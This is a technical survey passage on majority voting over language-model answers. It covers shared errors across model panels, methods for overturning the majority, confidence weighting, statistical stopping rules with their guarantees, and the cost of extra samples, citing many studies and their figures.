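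*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a similar pattern when nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel's vote scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%. On two related datasets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than the best member.

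All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. In about half of the errors on these pairs, the models chose "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. The models therefore shared a bias towards that answer.

The experiment also changed the prompt for all nine models at once:

| Prompt | Average correlation between two models' errors | Accuracy of the vote |
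|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.391 | 72.0% |
| Reworded | 0.394 | 72.5% |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.399 | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 0.456 | 69.2% |

None of the new prompts removed the shared errors, and asking for a chain of thought made them more common. Every model received the same new prompt, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the votes came from differently worded prompts.

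The paper argues that the models' errors are more strongly related than item difficulty can explain. But it measures difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and a pair of sentences that is easy for people may be hard for every model.

Choosing different models does not guarantee a better vote. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* examined every group of three models from large pools. The vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on a broad knowledge test, 4.68% on TruthfulQA, and 0.61% on questions that require facts from several documents. Yet in every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. The comparison slightly favours the best member, because the experiment identified it using the same questions that were used to score the vote.

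Choosing models carefully can reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared the texts that models wrote in response to unrelated prompts. It measured the similarity of two models by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. Groups chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. A user who can only change the prompt of one model cannot get variety this way.

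### Which shared errors a new prompt can break

The Colombian law paper lists likely causes for its ten hardest questions. The table combines most of these with other causes of shared error.

| Cause | Example | What a new prompt can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Questions about Resolution 368 of 2014, whose text the models did not receive | Supply the text; rewording the question adds nothing |
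| Recent event | A Constitutional Court ruling from 2024 that the models' training data did not cover | Supply the ruling |
| Misconception from training | A false belief that is common in the training text | Help only if the model has also learned the correct fact |
| Attractive wrong option | A specific option looks plausible, but the right answer is "both" or "none" | Possibly help, for example by asking for an answer before showing the options |
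| Instruction common to all variants | Every variant demands a one-word reply to a question that needs calculation | Help if it drops the instruction |
| Ambiguous question | The point from which criminal law protects life, on which legal scholars disagree | State one reading, without knowing which reading the answer key assumes |
| Faulty question or answer key | An option that reads "thirty percent (10%)" | Nothing |

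Rewording works best when the model has the necessary knowledge but the original wording leads it away from the answer, as with the prompts tuned to counter a bias towards accepting proofs. When the model lacks that knowledge, it has to guess whatever the wording, and the guesses may agree because one option looks more plausible than the rest.

An obvious change of prompt may not correct a shared error. The Colombian law study already prompted each model to analyse all four options and give a reason for rejecting each wrong one, yet all 15 models missed the two questions whose right answer was "both" or "none". Asking for the answer before showing the options would be a larger change, but the study did not test it.

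It is also hard to prove that a shared error came from the training data. In *Nine Judges*, the three pairs with the most closely related errors each consisted of models from two different companies. Overlapping training data could explain this, but so could similar training methods or items that are hard for any language model. The models' answers alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

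A wrong answer key can make a successful vote look like a failure. Suppose the model gives the true answer 60% of the time but the key lists another answer. As the number of votes grows, the vote returns the true answer more often and its measured accuracy falls. This looks the same as a systematic error until someone checks the question. Ambiguous items cause a milder version of this problem. If 55 of 100 annotators choose one label and 45 choose another, a panel of models that agrees on the less popular label has not clearly made a mistake.

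### Agreement as a warning sign

The split of the votes may give some warning of an error even when its cause is unknown. In *Nine Judges*, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the others. It was still wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Agreement is a weaker sign of a correct answer on harder questions, as Ding's data on graduate-level science showed.

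Jourlin (2026) reports an "agreement paradox" in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*. He took 181 questions that require several facts and that no version of a small model he had trained could answer correctly. He then sampled five answers to each from GPT-OSS 20B at a temperature of 0.7.

| Samples that gave the winning answer | Questions | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 84 | 21.4% |
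| Two or three | 74 | 31.1% |
| One | 23 | 4.3% |

Accuracy was lower with strong agreement (18 right answers out of 84) than with moderate agreement (23 out of 74), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Accuracy was by far the lowest when all five samples disagreed.

The choice of questions also makes agreement look less reliable than it is. Suppose a model's repeated samples agree on 700 of 1,000 questions, and the agreed answer is right on 630 of them, or 90%. If a second model fails 60 of those 630 questions and 60 of the other 70, the agreed answer is right on only half of the 120 questions the second model failed. Selecting failed questions removes most of the cases where the agreed answer was right and keeps most of the cases where it was wrong.

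Using the set of failed questions also exaggerates the benefit of voting. Jourlin reports that the vote raised GPT-OSS's score from zero to 23.2%, taking zero as the baseline because no model had solved these questions at a temperature near zero. However, in his earlier test of eight models on the same questions, GPT-OSS scored 17.7% with a single answer. The vote averaged 21.7% over five repetitions, a gain of about 4 points. Phi-4 averaged 13.0% with the vote, slightly less than the 13.3% it scored with a single answer.

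On the full set of 500 questions, Jourlin drew five answers per question from Phi-4, kept the most common answer if at least four agreed, and passed the other 45% of questions to GPT-OSS. This scored 55.2%, compared with 49.6% for Phi-4's votes alone and 52.4% when he passed on the same share of questions at random. Low agreement therefore helped to identify questions that needed a second model. However, the method can't correct a wrong answer that Phi-4 gives at least four times out of five, because that question never reaches GPT-OSS.

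### When an extra opinion makes the vote worse

Adding another model's opinion helps correct shared errors only if that model is reliable on the questions where the vote is close. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, drew seven samples per question from one model and marked each as right or wrong. Shu then replaced one of the seven marks with the mark for a second model's response and checked whether the majority changed. One replacement can change the majority only if the original vote was four to three.

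| Sampled model | Second model | Votes decided by one | Change in accuracy on those votes | Change over all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59 of 570 | +24.2 points | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mathematics | GPT-4o mini | 51 of 380 | −11.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, programming | GPT-4.1 mini | 14 of 248 | −24.5 points | −1.4 points |

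With three right marks out of seven, the replacement helps if the second model is right and takes the place of one of the four wrong marks. With four right marks, it does harm if the second model is wrong and takes the place of a right one. Averaged over the seven marks it could replace, the change in accuracy on close votes is:

G = 4/7 × [s₃a₃ − s₄(1 − a₄)]

Here s₃ and s₄ are the shares of close votes with three and four right marks, and a₃ and a₄ are the second model's accuracy on each kind. When GPT-4o mini was the second model, three-quarters of the close votes had four right marks, and the model was right on only 57.9% of those. It therefore had many more chances to make a right result wrong than to correct a wrong one.

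The second model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect. GPT-4.1 mini was right on about 87% of the programming tasks, almost the same as the model it was meant to help, but on only 35.7% of the 14 close votes. Those votes came from only nine different tasks, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The harm nearly disappears in an ordinary vote, which counts the answers themselves. Marking responses as right or wrong requires the answer key and treats all wrong answers as the same. When Shu counted answers, replacing one of DeepSeek's with one of GPT-4o mini's lowered accuracy on close votes by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A weak model's wrong answer is often one that no other sample gave, so it rarely wins. The risk is greater on yes-or-no questions, where every wrong vote supports the same answer.

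Shu also tried to get better answers from GPT-4o mini itself. The majority of 17 further samples was right 63.9% of the time, no better than a single sample at 64.1%. Prompting the model to act as a meticulous checker and lowering the temperature gave 63.5%. Neither method produced a reliable gain on close votes.

### Overturning the majority

A program can look for evidence that the runner-up is right instead of adding a vote. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, gathered this evidence from the same model. They drew 24 ordinary samples, then had the model describe how the solutions behind each leading answer interpret the question, such as the quantity and units it asks for. Some new prompts asked the model to state its own interpretation before solving the problem, and others suggested one of the earlier interpretations as a hypothesis.

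The program switches to the runner-up if this score is positive:

Δ = ln[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f ln[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g ln[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

The counts b₁ and b₂ are the original votes for the leader and the runner-up. The counts f and g are the votes from prompts that asked for an interpretation and prompts that suggested one, respectively. The factors r_f and r_g are the shares of responses in each of these two extra sets that chose the leader or the runner-up, so a set with many other answers has less influence.

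In one example, the leader had 18 original votes and the runner-up had 4. The runner-up then won by 13 to 8 when the model stated its own interpretation and by 4 to 0 when the prompt suggested one. If both factors are 1, the score is −1.335 + 0.442 + 1.609 = 0.716, and the program correctly switches to the runner-up. But the formula is risky, because four responses to a leading prompt outweighed an original lead of 14 votes.

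Cai and colleagues tested the method with three models on three sets of mathematics problems. It changed 168 of about 6,300 results, turning 78 wrong answers into right ones and 35 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain was about 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall for any model on any problem set. The method used more responses than the original vote, and they did not compare it with an ordinary vote using the same number of responses. On school arithmetic, however, an ordinary vote over 56 samples did no better than one over 24, so the gains there probably came from more than extra sampling.

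In the same experiment, accuracy fell when Cai and colleagues replaced the ordinary vote with a vote over the reframed prompts. These prompts helped only as extra evidence that could occasionally overrule a strong default. Asking the model to review its own solutions and ranking the solutions by the model's internal activity also did more harm than good.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical classifier on labelled examples to predict when a vote of three different models should be overruled. The models answered 1,754 questions and debated each one for two rounds. After the debates, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of these splits. The classifier used 22 features of each debate, such as which models had changed their answers and whether the dissenter had introduced new arguments.

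The classifier switched to the dissenter's answer on 48 questions; 39 of the switches were good and 9 were bad. When GPT-4o read the same debates and chose a side, it made 70 good switches and 94 bad ones. A judge can therefore find more of the suppressed right answers and still lower overall accuracy.

The counts of bad switches may be too high. They are correct only if the majority was right whenever the dissenter was wrong, but both can be wrong on a question with several options. If the majority had been right in all those cases, split votes would have been about as accurate as unanimous ones, which seems unlikely.

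The classifier's gain of 1.71 points may also be too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate switching threshold for each of the six benchmarks, using the same predictions they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six, the gain fell to 1.08 points. The method also needs labelled disagreements for training, and one benchmark provided only 33.

### Confidence weights

Giving more weight to confident answers fails if the model is equally confident in its mistakes. When five of seven votes share an error, the two correct votes win only if each has more than 2.5 times the weight of an incorrect one. The probability-based weights in the earlier experiments rarely separated correct answers from incorrect ones that well.

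A model's stated confidence can be even less informative. After Jourlin trained a small model on question-answering examples, the model output a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, right or wrong, because it had learned to write that number as part of the format.

Weights based on past accuracy help when some voters are much better than others, but they cannot correct an error that the best voters share. In *Nine Judges*, weighting each model by its accuracy on labelled items raised the vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights that also accounted for correlations between errors were less stable. They helped on a set of preference judgements but did worse than the plain vote on one of the language datasets.

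### Checks from outside the vote

Running code adds evidence from outside the original vote. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, it corrected some wrong votes without making any right ones wrong. The computer does the calculations, which removes one source of error.

But a program cannot correct the model's reading of the question. If the model takes Henry's second stop to be 15 miles after the first, instead of 15 miles before the end of the trip, its program will run without an error and give 15 miles as the distance between the stops. Eight programs based on the same misreading would all return this wrong answer. Tests with known results can expose such mistakes, but most questions do not come with tests.

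When a model lacks a fact, the equivalent check is to look it up. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends giving models access to legal sources, though it tested them without that access. A system that searches for sources can still retrieve the wrong document or misread a relevant one. The paper cites a study in which commercial legal research tools in the United States gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they searched for sources.

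## Stopping rules: how many votes are enough

A few votes are enough to identify a model's most common answer if it gives that answer 95% of the time, but thousands may not be enough if its two leading answers are almost equally likely. Any fixed number of votes is therefore too large for some questions and too small for others. A stopping rule uses the votes so far to determine whether to draw another sample.

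The most cautious rule stops only when the remaining votes cannot change the winner. With a budget of 40 votes, this takes at least 21 votes even if they all agree, so the rule never saves more than 19. To save more, a rule must predict the remaining votes, and it may then stop on an answer that would have lost the full vote.

### Adaptive-Consistency and its 95% threshold

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which later work often uses as a baseline. The rule looks only at the leader and the runner-up, which have v₁ and v₂ votes. Let q be the leader's share of the probability that the model gives to these two answers. The rule starts by treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Given the votes, the probability that the leader really is the more common of the two is:

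P(q > ½) = ∫ q^v₁ (1 − q)^v₂ dq from ½ to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

Sampling stops when this probability passes a threshold, usually 0.95, or when the budget runs out. After n unanimous votes the probability is 1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹. Three votes give 0.9375 and four give 0.969, so four are needed to pass 0.95. If the runner-up has one vote, 5 to 1 gives 0.9375 and 6 to 1 gives 0.965, so the minimum rises from four votes to seven.

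Aggarwal and colleagues tested three models, now old, on a total of 17 benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning and programming.

| Model | Samples, fixed budget | Samples, Adaptive-Consistency | Accuracy, fixed budget | Accuracy, Adaptive-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40 | 10.0 | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 40 | 21.7 | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | 104.1 | 49.4 | 69.7% | 69.8% |

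The rule saved the least with Vicuna, the least accurate of the three. The paper reports slightly larger savings than the table implies, such as a factor of 4.4 instead of 4.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, probably because it averages the factors for separate benchmarks.

### Why repeated checking needs a stricter rule

A rule that stops at a threshold of 0.95 can choose the wrong answer more than 5% of the time. Suppose a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%. The first four votes all go to the less common answer with probability 0.49⁴, or 5.8%, so the error rate exceeds 5% at the first possible stop. The rule can also stop wrongly at 6 to 1 or 8 to 2, which brings the total to about 10% by the tenth vote. Each check adds another chance of stopping on the wrong answer. With an unlimited budget, the probability of doing so approaches one half as the two answers become equally likely.

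On questions with two answers, the 5% figure holds on average if the values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the rule assumes, but real questions may not fit that assumption. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), a study of how providers could pad their bills under a stopping rule, also notes that the threshold does not necessarily bound the error.

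Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, proposed a rule that does have such a bound, called PPR-1v1. If the model can give K different answers, and δ is the permitted chance of returning one that is not the most common, sampling stops when:

(v₁ + v₂ + 1)! / (v₁! v₂!) × (½)^(v₁ + v₂) ≤ δ / (K − 1)

With two answers and δ = 0.05, seven unanimous votes give 8/128, or 0.0625, and eight give 9/256, or 0.035. The rule therefore needs eight unanimous votes, twice as many as Adaptive-Consistency. The table shows how many votes the leader needs under each rule.

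| Votes for the runner-up | Adaptive-Consistency at 0.95 | PPR-1v1, two answers, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 |

A gambling argument explains why the guarantee still holds when the votes are checked after each one. A gambler starts with one coin and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the two answers were equally likely. The gambler divides the coin evenly among strategies, one for each possible value of q. The gambler's wealth is then 1 divided by the left side of the formula, so eight unanimous votes turn one coin into 256/9, or about 28.4 coins.

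If the answers really are tied, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at one coin. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler in this position has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ coins, which is 20 coins for δ = 0.05. This bound covers all the checks together, however many there are. Adaptive-Consistency's posterior probability has no such bound.

Jain and colleagues extend the argument to answers that are not tied by applying it to every value of q. The values against which the gambler has not yet won 1/δ coins form a range, and with probability at least 1 − δ this range always contains the true value. Sampling stops when the range no longer includes ½. With K possible answers, where K is more than two, the most common one could lose to any of K − 1 rivals, so the rule divides δ among them. For a question with four options, sampling then stops after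 ten unanimous votes.

### Certifying a majority or a unique winner

PPR-1v1 requires the number of possible answers in advance, which open questions do not provide. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, proposed the Martingale Majority Certificate, which counts each vote as either for the leading answer or against it. It certifies that the model gives this answer more than half the time. As Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, describe the test, it stops after n votes when the answer's lead over all other answers combined reaches roughly:

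√(2n [ln(1/ε) + ½ ln n])

If the permitted error ε is 0.05, the expected lead of an answer with probability 0.8 reaches this boundary after about 26 votes. With probability 0.6, it takes about 290. An answer with a probability below 0.5 can pass the boundary only by error. This excludes many useful votes. For example, the right answer won without a majority on a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B's mathematics problems.

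CITE, which Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, introduced in May 2026, certifies that an answer is the unique most common one, with or without a majority. The user must choose the answer to be tested before counting begins, for example by drawing a few pilot samples that do not count as evidence. The program then stops when two conditions hold:

1. The chosen answer beats the runner-up. A gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1 + λ with each vote for the chosen answer and shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ with each vote for the runner-up. Averaged over several stakes λ, it must reach 3/ε, which is 60 for ε = 0.05.
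2. The chosen answer beats any answer that has not appeared yet. A lower bound on its probability must exceed an upper bound on the probability of every unseen answer. The upper bound after t votes is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u ≤ ε/3.

The bet in the first condition and the two bounds in the second can each fail with probability ε/3. For ε = 0.05, an unseen answer could have a probability as high as 0.35 after 12 votes, but only 0.066 after 100. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected number of votes is at most on the order of 1/Δ² + 1/p, where p is the chosen answer's probability and Δ is its lead over the runner-up's probability. This bound does not depend on how many different answers the model could give.

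CITE's advantage over the majority certificate is largest when answers are scattered. In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the winner in 93% of runs within 512 votes, after about 234 on average. The majority certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 votes. On olympiad-level science problems, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many winners as the majority certificate within 1,024 votes. On decisions about emergency-room patients, where answers were concentrated, the two methods differed little, and CITE needed about 12 votes on average with Qwen3-30B.

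The fixed target is a practical drawback because, if the runner-up leads in the pilot samples, the test will probably run until the budget is gone. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version that follows the changing leader could be as fast.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting letters

On multiple-choice questions, a program can bet on the probabilities that the model computes at the end of each chain of reasoning. This is how ASC-D works, the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues built on their analysis of such votes. For each pair of answers k and j, every chain multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

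1 + λ(θₖ − θⱼ)

θₖ and θⱼ are the two answers' probabilities after that chain. In one recorded chain, the options A to D had probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. A drawn letter would give B either a full vote or none, while the probabilities give it a lead of 0.17 over A. The rule stops when the leader's wealth against every rival, averaged over several stakes, reaches (K − 1)/δ.

Huang and colleagues compared the rules on 90 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-1.7B at 95% confidence. The table shows the average number of chains needed when the gap between the top two answers was typically wide or narrow.

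| Typical gap | ASC-D | PPR-1v1 | CITE, adapted to four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 0.10 | 76.9 | 1,733 | 1,712 |

The very large saving in the second row comes from an artificial test. The experiment flattened the recorded probabilities to narrow the gaps, which also made the probabilities more alike from chain to chain. This method gains most when they are alike. With unaltered probabilities and at most 128 chains, ASC-D stopped on the most common answer in 90.8% of runs with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 88.7% for PPR-1v1. ASC-D's advantage was larger with Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 36.1%.

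### Windows, confidence and shared budgets

Many practical rules give up guarantees to save more samples. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, a 2024 rule, stops when all answers in a recent window agree, but in a short window they can all be the less common answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A window of four is unanimous about 16% of the time, and about one in six of those unanimous windows has the less common answer. With a window of eight, that share falls to about one in 27, but fewer than 2% of windows are unanimous.

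*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several stopping rules on five benchmarks, with a maximum of 16 samples. It used two 7-billion-parameter models: a reasoning model for the two harder benchmarks and Qwen2.5-7B for the other three.

| Rule | Average samples | Average accuracy | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 | 16.0 | 73.0% | 50.0% |
| Window of 8 | 12.5 | 72.6% | 48.0% |
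| Window of 4 | 9.1 | 72.5% | 48.0% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 8.6 | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| CGES, best-saving version | 6.7 | 72.5% | 47.9% |
| Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency | 5.2 | 71.0% | 46.4% |

Most of the apparent loss in the first four stopping rules comes from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, and early stopping may not be the cause. An answer with eight votes can at worst be tied in a vote of 16, so the window of eight should almost always return the same winner as the full vote, yet it scored 2 points lower. Something else must have differed, such as the samples or the tie-breaking method, and it could have lowered the other rules' scores too.

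Confidence-Guided Early Stopping (CGES), a method from Aghazadeh and colleagues, gives each response a confidence score c, usually calculated from token probabilities, and treats c as the chance that the response is right. For each of the K candidate answers, it multiplies together c for every response that gave that answer and (1 − c)/(K − 1) for every response that did not. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products and stops sampling if any result passes a threshold.

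Suppose two samples answer 25 with a confidence of 0.9 each, and three answer 40 with a confidence of 0.6 each. With a third candidate representing all unseen answers, 25 scores 0.92 and beats the majority answer. The same arithmetic makes confident mistakes harmful. If the first two samples give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 each, that answer already scores 0.988.

CGES averaged 2.4 samples on school arithmetic but 12.4 on GPQA, where confidence barely distinguished right from wrong responses. The savings are somewhat optimistic because Aghazadeh and colleagues chose the threshold for each benchmark using the same results shown in the table. They picked the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote, or the highest available if none did.

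The method also cut the calculated time per question from 46 to 24 seconds, but this calculation assumes that the samples run one after another. A fixed vote can run all 16 in parallel, while a stopping rule has to wait for earlier answers before drawing more. Someone who cares more about speed than computation may prefer the fixed vote, or a rule that draws samples in small batches.

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines confidence with Adaptive-Consistency in a method called ReASC. If the first response is confident enough, the program returns it without a vote. Otherwise it adds up weighted votes, and *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives the weight of a response with confidence s as:

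max(1, exp(λ(s − μ)/σ))

The constants μ and σ describe typical confidence scores, and λ sets how strongly confidence counts. The program puts the weighted totals into the Adaptive-Consistency formula in place of v₁ and v₂. Two agreeing responses that each have a weight of 2 count as four votes, which is enough to stop at the 0.95 threshold. Every response counts as at least one vote, however low its confidence.

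On questions that passed the first stage, these weights reduced Gemma3-27B's computation, compared with plain counts, by 41% on school arithmetic, where accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and by 18% on competition mathematics, where it fell by 0.3 points. With Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, computation fell by 23% and accuracy rose by 1 point.

A user with many questions can also move samples from one question to another. *Make Every Penny Count* (2024) proposes Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency, which ranks the questions by difficulty, identifies an easy group that needs only one sample each, and predicts how many samples each of the others needs. Drawing all of a question's predicted samples at once avoids processing the same prompt again for each new sample. In Aghazadeh and colleagues' comparison, this rule used the fewest samples, 5.2 per question, but lost 2 points of accuracy.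 The 5.2 excludes about 0.6 calls per question for the ranking.

Stopping rules applied to each question separately use most of their samples on near ties, where each extra vote does least to identify the winner. Blend-ASC, proposed by Feng and colleagues, addresses this weakness by allocating samples across questions as the votes come in.

### Stopping when prose and a program agree

Agreement may be stronger evidence when the two answers come from different methods. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternate between a prompt that asks for a solution in prose and one that asks for a program, which is then run. The first response of each kind uses a temperature of zero, and later ones use 0.7. In the fastest version, sampling stops as soon as any prose answer matches any program's answer. The Adaptive-Consistency test runs at the same time,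 so sampling can also stop if one answer becomes dominant without a match.

The experiment used five models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to DeepSeek-R1, and 500 questions from each of five benchmarks of mathematics, finance and tables.

| Method | Average samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prose solutions | 40 | 84.6% |
| 40 programs | 40 | 82.9% |
| 20 of each, plain vote | 40 | 85.6% |
| Adaptive-Consistency, prose only | 7.2 | 84.6% |
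| Stop at any match between prose and program | 4.3 | 85.4% |
| Stop only if the first two responses match | 6.3 | 85.6% |

The first prose solution and the first program agreed on 78.6% of the questions, so those questions needed only two samples. Accuracy was lower when Saparkhan and colleagues instead stopped after the first two prose solutions agreed.

The third row is also an equal-budget test of varied prompts, and here the mixture beat 40 repetitions of either prompt. Part of the gain may come from running the programs rather than from varying the prompts.

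The paper reports that when prose and program agree, the answer is "safe" more than 99% of the time. An answer counts as safe if it is correct or if the full vote of 40 samples would also have been wrong. The figure therefore shows that stopping early loses little accuracy compared with the full vote, but it doesn't measure how often the answer is right.

In the wrong matches the paper describes, both solutions misread the question in the same way. Some pairs treated a company's break-even year as its first profitable year, and others applied a recurring pay rise only once. The method also depends on a model that can write programs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra training in both formats scored 49.8% on competition mathematics when stopping at any match, compared with 51.4% when using 40 prose solutions.

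### When the votes come from different prompts

The tests with guarantees assume that every vote is an independent draw from the same answer distribution. When the prompts vary, choosing one at random for each vote preserves this assumption. The test then applies to the most common answer when the answer distributions are averaged over the prompts.

If the program works through a list of prompts in a fixed order, each answer's probability changes from vote to vote, and the order can decide the winner. Suppose ten prompts each produce one greedy answer, six giving A and four giving B, so the full vote returns A. If the four B prompts come first, Adaptive-Consistency stops after four votes and returns B. Shuffling the list reduces the chance that those four come first to 1 in 210. If the list is short and used only once, the program can avoid the risk by stopping only when the remaining prompts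 cannot change the winner.

When a program goes through the same m prompts repeatedly, it can keep the guarantee of a betting test by checking only at the end of each complete round. Let μᵢ be the probability of answer b minus that of answer a under prompt i. A bet on b with stake λ multiplies the expected wealth by 1 + λμᵢ. Over a whole round, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, the expected factor satisfies:

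Πᵢ (1 + λμᵢ) ≤ (1 + λμ̄)ᵐ

If b does not lead on average, μ̄ is zero or negative and the right side is at most 1. Expected wealth then cannot grow from one round to the next, so Ville's limit still holds. Expected wealth can grow within a round if the prompts that favour b come first, so checking after every vote is unsafe.

None of the rules above comes with a proof for a fixed rotation of prompts, but Saparkhan and colleagues tried one of them, Adaptive-Consistency, on the pooled votes from their two alternating prompts, checking after every vote. It needed 8.2 samples on average, compared with 7.2 for prose alone and 4.3 for stopping at a match. Accuracy was similar to that of their other mixed methods. Pooling ignores whether an answer has support from both prompts.

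A different problem arises when a program picks one prompt at random and repeats it. The test then certifies the most common answer under that prompt, which may not be the most common across prompts. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe analyse this dependence for any group of votes with a shared cause. In one simulation, the tested answer lacked a majority on average but had one in 37% of the groups. A test with a nominal error limit of 5% certified it in 32% of groups. When they treated each group's average as a single observation and tested across groups, the certification rate was 3.3% in the hardest case, an exact tie.

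The experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 use different questions as the groups, not different wordings of one question. On AIME problems, the answer chosen from pilot samples averaged less than half the votes, but the test certified a majority on 24% of the problems. Those certificates may all be correct for their individual problems, and would be wrong only if taken as a claim about the model's average behaviour on the benchmark.

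The same analysis shows how to divide a budget if the prompts are a random selection from a larger pool. When only the answers cost anything, one vote per prompt gives the most precise estimate of the average. If each new prompt costs c_p, each answer costs c_r, and votes from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the best number of votes per prompt is about:

√((c_p / c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

For example, if writing and processing a new prompt costs as much as four answers and ρ is 0.2, the program should draw four answers from each prompt.

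### A certified answer can still be wrong

The guarantees in these tests apply only to identifying the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, all the rules met the 95% target for identifying the most common answer, but the answers they returned were correct only 71% to 73% of the time. Raising the confidence level would not have helped with the errors, because on those questions the most common answer was usually wrong.

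A strong systematic error makes voting stop sooner. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, Adaptive-Consistency returns that answer after four votes in 81% of runs.

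## Cost and accuracy in competitions and deployed systems

A stopping rule reduces the number of samples, but whether the remaining ones are worth generating depends on their cost and on how else the same money or time could be used.

### What a vote costs

Providers usually charge less per input token than per output token. N samples of similar length contain about N times as many output tokens as one sample, but the cost of the input may grow more slowly. If all the samples come from one prompt, the model can process it once, store its key-value cache and reuse the cache for every sample. The model must process different prompts separately, except for any text they share at the start, because a token's cache entries depend on everything before it.

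In the following example, an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, and reusing cached input is free. The costs are in units of one output token.

| Task | One answer | Eight answers, one prompt | Eight answers, eight prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-token question, 5,000-token answers | 5,040 | 40,040 | 40,320 |
| 50,000-token contract, 500-token answers | 10,500 | 14,000 | 84,000 |

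Varying the prompt adds less than 1% to the cost of the vote on the short question, but makes the vote on the contract six times as expensive. A user can avoid most of the extra cost on the contract by putting it before the varied instruction, so that all eight prompts share the cached part.

Running the samples in parallel saves time but no money. The program can't count the votes until the slowest sample finishes, unless it cancels samples that take too long.

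### The price of one more right answer

Let c be the cost of one sample, and let A₁ and A_N be the accuracy of one sample and of a vote over N. The cost of each additional right answer is:

(N − 1)c / (A_N − A₁)

Loo's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics show how fast the cost of each additional right answer can rise. Going from one sample to three raised accuracy by 1.2 points, or about 167 extra samples per additional right answer. Going from three to 15 added only 0.4 points, or 3,000 extra samples per additional right answer. At 2 cents a sample, each additional right answer would cost about $3.30 in the first step and $60 in the second. The $60 figure is very uncertain because it depends on one or two problems, and neither figure includes the cost of running the model that picked the final answer.

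Moghe and Chin spent $0.25 per puzzle on their basic system, which solved 57.5% of 400 visual puzzles. An extended version, which could look for new patterns when its first hypothesis failed, solved 67.25% at $0.62 per puzzle. The extension therefore cost an extra $148 for 39 more solved puzzles, or about $3.80 each. Within the basic system, spending more on independent analyses of a puzzle was most effective, while writing more programs from the same analyses soon stopped helping.

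Additional correct answers cost far more in research mathematics. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on unpublished problems, gave five systems the same ten problems in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven with one query per problem, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic system, solved nine for $1,888. Its two additional solutions cost $926 each, compared with about $5 per solution for Astra. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil also solved two more problems than OpenAI's model, at about $1,540 per additional problem.

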